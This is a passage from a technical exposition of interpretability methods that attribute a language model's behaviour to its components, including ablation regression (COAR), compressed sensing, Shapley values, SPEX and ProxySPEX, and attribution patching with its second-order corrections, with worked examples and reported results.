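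Ablating a much higher fraction of components can work when each ablation is mild. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) applied COAR's regression to ten models that answer questions about images. They asked each model to name the main object in a picture. They ablated a head by replacing what it reads from the picture with an average over 100 other pictures, so the head could still process the text of the question. Each of their 10,000 masks per picture ablated 75% of the heads. In every model, the linear formula still explained, on average, more than 77% of the variance on held-out masks.

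Ablating heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B had revealed little, because for 80% of the pictures no single head accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit. One would expect this if many heads carry the same information. In the three-part network, a 75% ablation fraction gives each redundant part a coefficient of 3, compared with 0.2 at 5%.

Kim and colleagues checked the coefficients by starting with every head ablated and restoring heads in order of importance until the logit had recovered 80% of its normal value. Ranking heads by the regression required restoring fewer of them than ranking by single ablations or by how much each head attends to the picture. The researchers then refitted the formula at ablation fractions from 12.5% to 87.5%. Fractions above 50% gave the best rankings, with little difference among them. The restoring test favours high fractions because it runs the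 network with most heads ablated, but high fractions also did better in the reverse test, which removes the top-ranked heads from the intact network until the logit is nearly gone.

The cost remains high. One picture took about 0.81 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly 160 hours for 200 pictures.

### Finding a few heads with few runs

Ordinary regression needs more masks than components, since otherwise many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. A researcher who expects nearly all the coefficients to be zero can use far fewer masks. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, recovers such sparse lists of numbers from a small number of combined measurements. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses it to find the attention heads that a language model needs for a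 particular skill.

The method assumes that only a few heads matter for the skill (sparsity). It also assumes that ablating several heads together does roughly as much damage as the sum of the separate ablations (additivity), so interactions can be treated as noise. Under these assumptions, if k of N heads matter, the number of measurements needed is in theory proportional to k·log(N/k). For 5 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, k·log(N/k) is about 27, but the theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality.

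Each measurement ablates a random set of heads and records the model's accuracy on a sample of the task, such as 100 GSM8K mathematics problems. Let y be the list of n accuracies, and let Φ be a table with one row per measurement and one column per head. Φ has a 1 where a head is ablated, the opposite of the mask convention used so far, so an important head gets a negative coefficient. The method solves

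x̂ = argminₓ [ (1/2n) ‖y − β₀ − Φx‖² + λ‖x‖₁ ],

where β₀ is a constant and ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This is the Lasso, a form of regression that charges a price λ for every unit of coefficient and so sets most coefficients to exactly zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) gives the same recipe for measuring how much a model's answer depends on each part of its input text. The five heads with the most negative coefficients become the candidates.

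With so few masks, the choice of masks matters. Each GSM8K mask for Llama-3.1-8B ablated 2% of the heads, or about 20. If 100 such masks were drawn independently, about 13% of the heads would never be ablated, and the regression could not estimate their effects. The researchers therefore balanced the masks so that each head was ablated about equally often, in this case twice.

They compared this with two greedy searches. The stepwise search ablates each remaining head in turn, keeps the most damaging ablation, and repeats until it has five heads. The one-shot search ablates each head once and takes the five whose ablation did the most damage. The table shows how many points Llama-3.1-8B lost on each task after ablation of the five heads each method chose, with the number of evaluations in brackets.

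| Task | Stepwise greedy | One-shot greedy | Random masks | Balanced masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.4 (5,120) | 47.9 (1,024) | 39.5 (200) | 48.4 (100) |
| Writing code (MBPP) | 20.0 (5,120) | 17.0 (1,024) | 9.4 (200) | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.9 (1,024) | 85.4 (400) | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 (5,120) | 43.4 (1,024) | 28.3 (100) | 34.5 (100) |

With balanced masks, the method roughly matched the one-shot search on mathematics and code, did better on swearing and did worse on rhyming. Across six Llama and Qwen models, ablating the five heads it selected lowered accuracy by 23 to 61 points on GSM8K and by 7 to 49 points on code. Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by less than 4 points. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 6 points, so the damage depends on which heads are ablated.

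The evaluation counts don't include the search for good settings. For each task, the researchers tried several numbers of masks and ablation fractions, and kept the combination whose selected heads did the most damage when ablated. Trying all nine recommended combinations with fresh masks each time would take 1,800 evaluations, more than the one-shot search needs. The method still saves evaluations for someone who already knows suitable settings or can reuse masks across settings.

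A large coefficient also doesn't show that a head is specific to the skill. The method sometimes picked heads in the first two layers whose removal breaks the model in general. Without one of them, Llama-3.1-8B tends to repeat a single sentence when asked a mathematics problem. The researchers filtered these heads out by testing them on several tasks. Unlike the related ProxySPEX, their method doesn't estimate interactions between heads. It matched ProxySPEX on GSM8K using 300 evaluations, while ProxySPEX used 500.

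### What the low recall means

The researchers also checked whether their method finds the same heads as the one-shot search on GSM8K. They ran it three times at each budget and computed recall, the share of the one-shot search's top heads that also appear in the method's list of the same length.

| Evaluations | Top 2 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
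| 300 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

The researchers explain the low values by noting that only two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, have large effects. Ablating these two lowers accuracy by 35 points. The effects of the other heads are small, and with 100 problems a single changed answer moves accuracy by a point, so the order of these heads is largely noise. The two exhaustive greedy searches are consistent with this, since they share only three of their five heads on GSM8K and only one on code. A recall of 0.53 is therefore not far below the agreement between the two searches.

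But the ranking is also unreliable near the top, so noise among the minor heads can't be the whole explanation. With 100 evaluations, recall over three runs was 0.33, or 5 matches out of a possible 15. Finding both main heads in every run would have produced at least 6 matches, so at least one run missed one of them. In one list made with balanced masks, L15H13 ranks first but L16H21 only fourth, behind two heads that neither greedy search picked.

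The method is thus better at finding a set of heads whose removal does great damage than at determining what each head contributes. Someone who wants to claim that a particular head does arithmetic should ablate the five candidates one at a time, which takes only five more evaluations. Earlier research independently supports the two main heads, having found that L16H21 tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and L15H13 to the second. Recall compares lists of heads, so it doesn't measure how well the fitted formula predicts accuracy under new masks.

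### One equation for patching, gradients and random masks

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, writes most of the methods described so far as versions of one equation,

y = Ax + w.

Here A is a matrix, unrelated to part A of the three-part network. Each row lists how strongly one intervention changes each component. The list x holds the effects the researcher wants to know, y holds the measured responses, and w is everything the linear prediction misses.

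| Method | What x holds | What each row of the matrix does |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | The effect of each component alone | Changes one component |
| Regression on random masks | The effects that best add up to the joint results | Changes many components |
| Attribution patching | The gradient for each component | Not needed, as one backward pass gives all of x |
| Regression with pair terms | Effects of components and of pairs | Has extra entries for pairs changed together |

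The equation doesn't make these methods equivalent, because x differs from one to the next. In the three-part network, for example, part A has a separate effect of zero but a regression coefficient of 2. What the equation provides is a common way to describe their errors. Suppose that the output measure is smooth and that each intervention pushes activations by an adjustable amount ε, with responses divided by ε to make them comparable. Erramilli proves that

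|w| ≤ (L/2)·ε·D² + τ/ε + ν,

where L is a limit on how sharply the output curves, D² is the average squared distance that the mask moves the activations before scaling by ε, τ is measurement error present before the division, and ν is the remaining sampling error. A large push runs into curvature, while a small one magnifies measurement error. Masks that change more components usually move the activations further, which also increases the first term.

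This differs from textbook compressed sensing, where the noise doesn't depend on the choice of measurements. In a neural network, each mask changes the network being measured and so affects its own error, which means one can't choose the ablation fraction purely to make the regression easier to solve. The bound shows which quantities matter, but it can't be applied directly because Erramilli doesn't estimate L or τ for any network. It also doesn't cover accuracy, which jumps instead of changing smoothly.

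The preprint's more practical contribution is a rule for when to stop improving a predictor. Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of adjustable corrections that brings the error on held-out interventions within a chosen tolerance. It is 0 if the predictor is already within the tolerance and 1 if multiplying all its predictions by one factor is enough. If no correction of the chosen kind is enough, more measurements won't help and the formula needs new terms. This happens with the regression on the three-part network, which predicts 1 too high when A and B are both kept or both ablated and 1 too low when only one of them is ablated. No rescaling removes these errors, but adding a column for the product AB gives 4A + 4B − 4AB + C, which is exact for all eight masks.

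Erramilli first tested sparse recovery in a small transformer with 32 components, one for each combination of layer and token position. Four components accounted for 98.4% of the sum of the squared effects. A sparse fit to 12 joint interventions explained 93.5% of the variance on new masks, though Erramilli used further masks to choose how many components to keep. A fit that didn't assume sparsity needed 32 interventions to do as well, as many as testing each component alone would take.

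In larger models, whether a linear formula was enough depended on the components. For GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences, Erramilli ablated 240 combinations of the name movers, their backups and the negative name movers. A linear formula with one coefficient per head explained 76% of the variance on held-out masks. A linear formula based on the number of heads ablated in each group explained 75%, and adding one term for ablating name movers and negative name movers together raised this to 89%. Once the name movers are ablated, the negative name movers have little left to counteract, so ablating them too helps much less.

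Erramilli pushed Qwen-2.5-7B's activations at eight layers along directions that separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured the model's tendency to refuse. An additive formula explained 98.3% of the variance on held-out interventions, and adding all 28 pair terms didn't detectably improve the fit. The held-out pushes were between the two fitting sizes, so the test didn't require the formula to extrapolate. Erramilli also pushed activations along eight chosen directions rather than ablating heads, so the comparison with GPT-2 small doesn't show that components of larger models interact less.

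## Shapley values and interactions between components

A component's coefficient in a linear predictor depends on the ablation fraction. For example, A's coefficient ranges from 0 to 4 in the three-part network with output 4·(A or B) + C. The Shapley value is the average of a component's coefficients over all ablation fractions. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are components, and the proceeds are the network's output.

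### Definition and axioms

Let v(K) be the output measure when the network keeps only the components in the set K. With N components, the Shapley value of component i is

φᵢ = Σ_K [ |K|! (N − |K| − 1)! / N! ] · [ v(K ∪ {i}) − v(K) ],

where the sum runs over every set K that does not contain i. The difference on the right is the marginal contribution of i, the amount by which adding it to K raises the output. The fraction is the share of all N! orders in which exactly the members of K come before i. So φᵢ is the average marginal contribution of i over all orders in which someone could add components to a fully ablated network.

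Three parts have six possible orders.

| Order of adding | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The Shapley values rank A and B above C, whereas the single-ablation effects of 0, 0 and 1 put C first.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, argue for using these scores on networks because no other formula meets all of the following requirements:

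- The scores add up to the difference in output between the intact and the fully ablated network. Here 2 + 2 + 1 = 5.
- A component scores zero if adding it never changes the output, whichever others are present. A backup head that is idle in the intact network does not qualify, because it matters once other heads are gone.
- Two components score the same if they are interchangeable in every set. A and B therefore get 2 each.
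- If one output measure is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. A researcher can thus score each input separately and average the results.

These are requirements for dividing a total fairly, and none of them requires the scores to predict the output for masks between the empty and the full one.

### A Shapley score as a linear predictor

The scores do define a predictor, though, and it belongs to the same family as COAR's. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values solve a weighted regression on masks. They were scoring a model's inputs, but the theorem holds for any set of players. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the problem as choosing b and c₁, …, c_N to minimise

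Σ_K μ(K) · ( b + Σ_{i∈K} cᵢ − v(K) )²,  with  μ(K) = (N − 1) / [ (N choose |K|) · |K| · (N − |K|) ].

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the formula has to be exact for both. The best cᵢ are then the Shapley values.

In the three-part network, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3, and the solution is

prediction = 2A + 2B + C.

Unweighted regression gave the same coefficients but a constant of 1. The Shapley version's predictions are exact for four masks and 2 too low for the four that keep exactly one of A and B. Over all eight masks its R² is 1 − 2/3.25, or about 0.38, compared with 0.69 for the unweighted fit. Forcing the formula to be exact when all components are kept and when all are removed makes it less accurate, on average, for the masks in between. The drop in accuracy can be much larger in practice. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues,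 2025) notes that Shapley scores for the inputs of language models had an R² below zero on random masks, which is worse than always predicting the average.

Regression coefficients can also differ from Shapley values. If the output is 6 when at least one of three components is present and 0 otherwise, each component has a Shapley value of 2, but unweighted regression gives it 1.5. The two methods always agree when no interaction involves more than two components. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a 2016 paper, found that replacing the Shapley weights with another common weighting substantially changed how the regression assigned credit for non-linear effects.

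For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, masks that remove 1 to 14 heads receive about 30% of the total weight, and masks that keep only 1 to 14 receive another 30%. COAR instead uses masks that all remove the same small share of components.

Running all 2^N masks is infeasible, so KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's algorithm, samples masks with probability proportional to μ. Covert and Lee tested it on a model that predicts income from census data and found that nearly all its error came from random sampling rather than bias. They reduced this error by pairing each mask with its complement, which keeps the components that the first mask ablates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the result is only as good as the choice of v, which for components means the choice of ablation and output measure.

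### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou computed Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, and the 2,976 filters of SqueezeNet, which they trained to classify faces by gender. They ablated a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of images. In the main Inception-v3 experiment, the value function v was accuracy.

Their algorithm puts the filters in a random order, removes them one by one from the intact network, and records the change in v at each step. It saves computation in two ways:

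- It abandons an order once performance falls below a threshold, and counts the remaining filters in that order as contributing nothing. Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random is enough to break the network, so the algorithm skips over 90% of the steps.
- It tracks a confidence interval for each filter and keeps sampling only those whose interval still contains the 100th-largest score. On SqueezeNet this took 8.7% of the samples that ordinary sampling needed, and the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.988.

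Scoring Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

Removing the 10 highest-scoring filters cut Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. The researchers also scored filters by their contribution to recognising a single class, to accuracy on a set of faces balanced by gender and race, and to the success of adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to cause a chosen error. The table compares these results with those from neuron conductance, a gradient-based score.

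| Test | Shapley values | Neuron conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Filters removed to bring ImageNet accuracy down to chance | 30 | About 60 |
| Accuracy on carousels after removing 10 filters | 20% | 64% |
| Accuracy on balanced faces after removing harmful filters (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
| Filters removed to stop the attack | 16 | 20 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images after stopping the attack (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

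Accuracy on the faces of black women rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. The defence against attacks is weaker than it appears, because an attacker who knows which filters were removed can design a new attack on the edited network.

Shapley values also beat single ablations at finding the filters a class depends on. All these tests remove the top-ranked filters and measure the damage, so they support the ranking but don't measure how accurately the sum of the scores predicts performance under a new mask.

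### Heads, layers and experts in language models

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, used a similar algorithm on the 144 attention heads of XLM-R, a multilingual model they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only English examples. They suspected that some heads improve performance in one language and hurt it in others. Shapley values suit this question because they can be positive or negative, whereas the gradient-based score they compared against measures only how sensitive the output is to a head.

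Removing the heads whose scores were negative with high confidence, usually four to seven per language, raised accuracy significantly in 12 of 15 languages, for example from 70.6% to 73.3% in Thai. One head had a positive score for Swahili and a strongly negative score for the other 14 languages. The largest gain was on a part-of-speech task in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. Removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so choosing heads by score accounts for only part of that gain.

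*Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024) scored the attention and MLP layers of two Llama 3 models and of Mixtral 8x7B. The top three layers, all near the input, received between 29% and 38% of the total score. Removing any one of these layers reduced the model to guessing, while removing most others made little difference, so single ablations were enough to find the most important layers.

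Some recent scores apply the Shapley formula to quantities measured without ablation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many alternative MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) defines the value of a combination of experts as the number of times the router picks it. Removing 20% or 40% of the experts based on the resulting scores kept accuracy competitive, but the scores reflect the router's choices rather than each expert's effect on the output. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) similarly scores attention heads by how varied their attention patterns are, which also does not estimate the effect of ablating them.

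### Averaging over broken networks

Most of the sets in the Shapley formula leave a network that no longer works. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models*, argue that these sets distort the scores. If an eight-layer model keeps only layers 1 and 8, layer 8 receives input that six other layers should have processed first, so its contribution there is little guide to what it does in the full model. To score a layer, they therefore remove different combinations of only that layer and its nearest neighbours, and keep all the others. With windows of five layers, this takes 512 evaluations for the 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, compared with 4.3 billion for the full formula.

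Others keep the formula but skip the heavily ablated sets. Held and Yang stopped removing heads in each order once fewer than half remained, and Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi removed at most four layers. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi argue that skipping these sets inflates the scores but doesn't change their order, because a model already reduced to guessing can't get much worse, so every component's contribution in those sets is close to zero.

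This defence depends on the output measure. Accuracy levels off at chance, so broken networks add little to any component's score. But a logit difference can keep changing long after the answers have become useless, and those changes enter the average. The defence also fails if strong redundancy appears only when more components are removed than the cut-off allows. In the three-part network, masks that remove at most one part give C a score of 1 and the other two parts 0, so C ranks first, while the full Shapley values rank it last. A limit of four layers may be too strict for the same reason, since most layers can be removed one at a time with little damage.

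The main argument for the Shapley value also doesn't apply to a truncated score, because the score no longer satisfies the requirements that made the formula unique. Like COAR's coefficients, it is an average over a chosen range of masks.

### Adding interaction terms

Averaging a component's effect over masks hides how it interacts with other components, whichever masks a researcher chooses. For example, the Shapley value of A is 2 when the output is 4·(A or B) + C, where A and B are redundant, and also when the output is 4·(A and B) + C, where both are essential. Distinguishing the two cases requires an interaction term for the pair.

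Any function of masks is a sum of products of components. The coefficient of the product over a set R is

c_R = Σ_{T⊆R} (−1)^(|R| − |T|) · v(T).

In the redundant network, the interaction between A and B is v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. This is the coefficient of AB in the exact formula, 4A + 4B − 4AB + C. The Shapley value divides each coefficient equally among the components in its term, so A gets 4 from its own term and −2 from the AB term, for a total of 2.

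| | 4·(A or B) + C | 4·(A and B) + C |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from ablating A alone | 0 | 4 |
| Shapley value of A | 2 | 2 |
| Coefficient of A | 4 | 0 |
| Coefficient of A·B | −4 | 4 |

Interaction terms are difficult to include because there are so many of them. The heads of GPT-2 small form nearly half a million triples, and each triple would need its own coefficient.

### The Fourier expansion and SPEX

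Recent methods search for the few terms that matter, and they use a slightly different set of products. Let a, b and c be +1 when a part is kept and −1 when it is ablated. The three-part network becomes

output = 3.5 + a + b − ab + 0.5c.

This is its Fourier expansion, in which the coefficient of each product is the average, over all masks, of the output multiplied by that product. The products are uncorrelated across random masks, so their squared coefficients add up to the variance of the output: 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25. The pair term accounts for 1/3.25, or 31%, of this variance, which is the share that the best linear formula fails to explain. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, prefer these products to products of zeros and ones because products of zeros and ones amplify measurement noise.

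SPEX assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that they belong to small sets. It then designs the masks so that the results reveal which sets these are:

1. Choose a structured family of masks, 256 in the researchers' experiments. Within such a family many products take identical values, so their coefficients can only be measured as sums. Because few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain just one large coefficient.
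2. Repeat the measurements after switching a known group of components in every mask, from kept to ablated or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if its product contains an odd number of the switched components.
3. Read the set from the pattern of sign changes. The groups come from an error-correcting code, a tool for recovering messages from noisy channels, so a few misleading measurements do no harm.
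4. Subtract the coefficients found so far and look again at the remaining sums.

With 100 features, there are about 79 million possible sets of up to five. Butler and colleagues estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs in this case. Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences, rather than on components. In a film review with the phrase "never fails", it identified the two words as a pair, while methods that ignore interactions credited each word separately with positive sentiment.

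### ProxySPEX and the head-pruning experiment

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many runs because it also uses a second pattern: when a set interacts strongly, its smaller subsets usually do too. Butler and colleagues found this in samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. If a set of three interacted strongly, so did most of the pairs inside it. Removing one member from a strongly interacting set left another strongly interacting set more than 80% of the time.

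Decision trees are good at finding this kind of structure because they split on one component and then split again within each branch. ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it. It then converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in the researchers' tests. The method does worse when many components interact but smaller subsets of them do not, as when the output depends on whether an even or odd number of five components is present.

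Butler and colleagues applied ProxySPEX to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 231 multiple-choice questions on US history. They studied three groups of layers (1–3, 14–16 and 30–32), each with 96 heads. For each group, they drew 5,000 random masks that kept about half the heads and set the outputs of the rest to zero, then measured accuracy on 120 questions under each mask. This took about 2.5 hours per group on one H100 GPU. They fitted both ProxySPEX and a Lasso without interactions to the same measurements, and used each fitted formula to choose which heads to keep.

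On the remaining 111 questions, the heads chosen by ProxySPEX gave higher accuracy than those chosen by the Lasso at all three pruning levels in all three groups. They also did better than the best of 5,000 random sets of the same size. With so few questions, the standard error of each accuracy is 4 to 5 percentage points, so the consistent result across nine comparisons is better evidence than any single gap.

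Interactions, particularly between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the fitted variance in deeper layers. Some of these interactions may come from the design of the experiment. After zeroing heads, the researchers scaled up the remaining heads in the layer to compensate, which makes each head's contribution depend on how many others in its layer are present. Using accuracy as the output measure also creates apparent interactions. Neither effect obviously explains why interactions account for more of the variance in deeper layers.

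### When interactions are worth the extra runs

The linear method in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* matched ProxySPEX while using 300 evaluations instead of 500. Removing the five heads it found in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score by 41.1 points on GSM8K and 61.2 on a set of arithmetic problems, compared with 41.9 and 61.2 for the five heads ProxySPEX found. The linear method's search was also harder because it covered all 1,024 heads, while ProxySPEX searched only the 96 in layers 14 to 16, where the two main mathematics heads are.

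The comparison is a fair guide for finding a few dominant heads, because the two main heads have large effects of their own and a formula without interactions is enough to find them. It is a poor test of whether interactions help prediction, because neither method had to predict accuracy under new masks. It also used few masks. Butler and colleagues' experiments on text and images used at least 2·n·log₂(n) masks for n features, which would be about 1,260 for 96 heads, or about ten times as many as in this comparison. In those experiments, the Lasso stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while ProxySPEX kept improving.

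Interactions are more likely to be worth estimating when someone plans to remove many components at once or suspects that several do the same job. In Erramilli's regressions, an interaction term helped for the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small, but pair terms did not help for refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B. One can check whether interactions matter in a given case, with little computation, by fitting a linear formula and boosted trees to the same masks and comparing their errors on held-out masks.

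This comparison is only meaningful if the masks remove enough components. In 500 masks that each ablate 5% of the components, a given pair is missing together only about once, compared with about 125 times if each mask ablates half. But ablating half of a network usually breaks it. Butler and colleagues avoided this by working on one group of layers at a time, so that removing half of the group's 96 heads left more than 95% of the model's heads in place. As a result, their formulas can't include interactions between heads in different groups.

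## Gradient estimates and how to correct them

COAR, Shapley values and ProxySPEX require hundreds or thousands of ablation runs before they can predict anything. Attribution patching requires none, but its gradient-based estimates can be badly wrong. Researchers have looked for ways to detect and correct these errors without ablating every component.

### The first-order estimate

Let M(a) be the output measure as a function of one component's activation a on a given input. Patching changes a to a + δ, and a Taylor expansion splits the exact effect into terms of rising order:

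M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here ∇M is the gradient at a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as a moves. Attribution patching keeps the first term and drops the others. If a is a single number, the estimate is the slope times the distance.

On each prompt, one forward pass gives δ for every component and one backward pass gives every gradient. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

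If M(a) = 4a − a² and patching moves a from 0 to 2, the exact effect is M(2) − M(0) = 4. The slope at 0 is 4, so the first-order estimate is 4 × 2 = 8, twice the exact effect. The second derivative is −2, so the second-order term is ½ × (−2) × 2² = −4. Adding this term gives the exact effect because M has no higher-order terms.

Patching in the other direction, from 2 to 0, has an effect of −4. But the slope at 2 is zero, so the first-order estimate is also zero, and a researcher relying on it would dismiss the component. This kind of error is worse than an overestimate, because measuring the top-ranked components exactly will catch an overestimate but miss a component ranked near the bottom.

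The approximation works best for small changes. In Nanda's tests on GPT-2 small, it worked well for the outputs of attention heads and poorly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP. He offered the method as a way to generate hypotheses to test more rigorously.

### Early tests and the components they missed

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to edges and called this edge attribution patching. They compared it with exact patching in a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. For the outlying edges they examined, the output followed a curve like 4a − a² as they moved the activation from one value to the other, so the initial slope overestimated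 the total change.

Yet keeping the edges with the largest estimates recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. Errors in the size of the estimates matter less if they preserve the ranking. The hand-found circuits are imperfect, though, so this is a noisy test. Syed and colleagues also point out that the method cannot use KL divergence from the intact output. That divergence is at its minimum in the intact network, so its gradient is zero, which makes every estimate zero. Accuracy is also unusable, because it changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero between them.

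In 2024, Kramár and colleagues identified two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components, and built a variant called AtP* that addresses both.

The first is saturated attention. Suppose a head's attention to one token is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and patching moves the score s from 6 to −6. The attention falls from 0.998 to 0.002, but the curve is almost flat at 6, so the gradient estimate is a fall of only 0.03. AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two forward passes.

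The second problem is that a component's direct effect on the output can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.05, a tenth of its true value. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect breaks the cancellation. The problem matters most for single prompts, because cancellation tends to affect different components on different prompts.

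Either remedy can still leave important components off the shortlist. The researchers therefore patch random subsets of the components outside it and compare the effects of subsets with and without a given component. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on any missed effect, assuming that the effects of components patched together roughly add up.

In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the largest effects with less computation than any alternative the researchers tried, and AtP* usually improved on it. The researchers judged the methods by how well they ranked the effects and didn't test how close the estimated sizes were to the exact ones. Their results therefore support using gradients to decide which effects to measure, but don't show that gradient estimates can replace the measurements.

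### The second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, studied how large the errors are and where they come from. They found that the error comes mainly from the layers downstream of the patched component, not from the component's own nonlinearity, such as a neuron's activation function. In three models, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times the component's own curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the component's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

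They instead compute ½ δᵀHδ for the whole network. Differentiating ∇M·δ in a second backward pass gives the product Hδ directly, so they don't need the full matrix H. On Pythia-410M, the correction cut the typical error for attention heads from 4.4% to 1.0%, while their own implementation of AtP* reached 2.9%. For neurons patched before their activation function, it cut the error from 35.2% to 11.7%, compared with 33.8% for AtP*.

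If a patch moves the activation far, the second-order term can overshoot. In that case, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the correction at each step, which reduces the bound on the remaining error in proportion to 1/K². The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Network and task | First-order | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
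|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, John and Mary | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, John and Mary | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, John and Mary | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction works well on the John and Mary sentences, except for the one-step version on Pythia-410M. On factual prompts, where the researchers replaced one token with a random one, most of the error remains. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from a to a + δ, so it should approach the exact effect, but it had almost the same error on Gemma-2-2B (40.6%). Curvature along the path therefore does not obviously explain the remaining error.

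Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2·|first-order estimate|),

which compares the size of the correction with the size of the estimate. In the example where a moves from 0 to 2, R is 8/16 = 0.5, and the error is indeed half the estimate. On Pythia-410M, they used R to flag estimates that were off by more than 50%. A cut-off of 0.3 caught 89% of these, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. The area under the ROC curve was 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose above 0.97 once they set aside the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest effects.

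For example, L4H11, a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest exact effect (0.765), but its first-order estimate of 0.174 ranks 27th. Its R of 1.32 indicates that the estimate is unreliable, and the correction raises the estimate to 0.404, which ranks 12th.

Computing the score R requires the same second-order calculation as the one-step correction, so anyone who has the score already has the corrected estimate. The score is more useful for choosing which components to correct with several steps or measure exactly. The evidence is limited to models of up to 9 billion parameters and mostly to patches that change one token. The corrected estimates still cover only the effect of patching one component at a time.

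### Guided-AP on a single prompt

Guided-AP is the name that Zhang and colleagues give to their method of correcting gradient estimates with a few exact measurements. The single-prompt version works on one layer of neurons at a time, with a budget of 256 exact measurements:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw eight neurons at random from each.
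3. Measure these 64 neurons exactly and record each error, the exact effect minus the estimate.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Add the median of the 64 errors to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.

The procedure relies on many errors having the same sign. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign in about half of the combinations of prompt and layer. The median is a better correction than the mean because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are −0.1, −0.2, −0.2, −0.3 and 2, the median is −0.2 but the mean is 0.24, and adding the mean would make most estimates worse. The median worked better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

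Measurements spent on the sample are no longer available for checking large estimates. Zhang and colleagues write the net gain as

gain = H − E − C,

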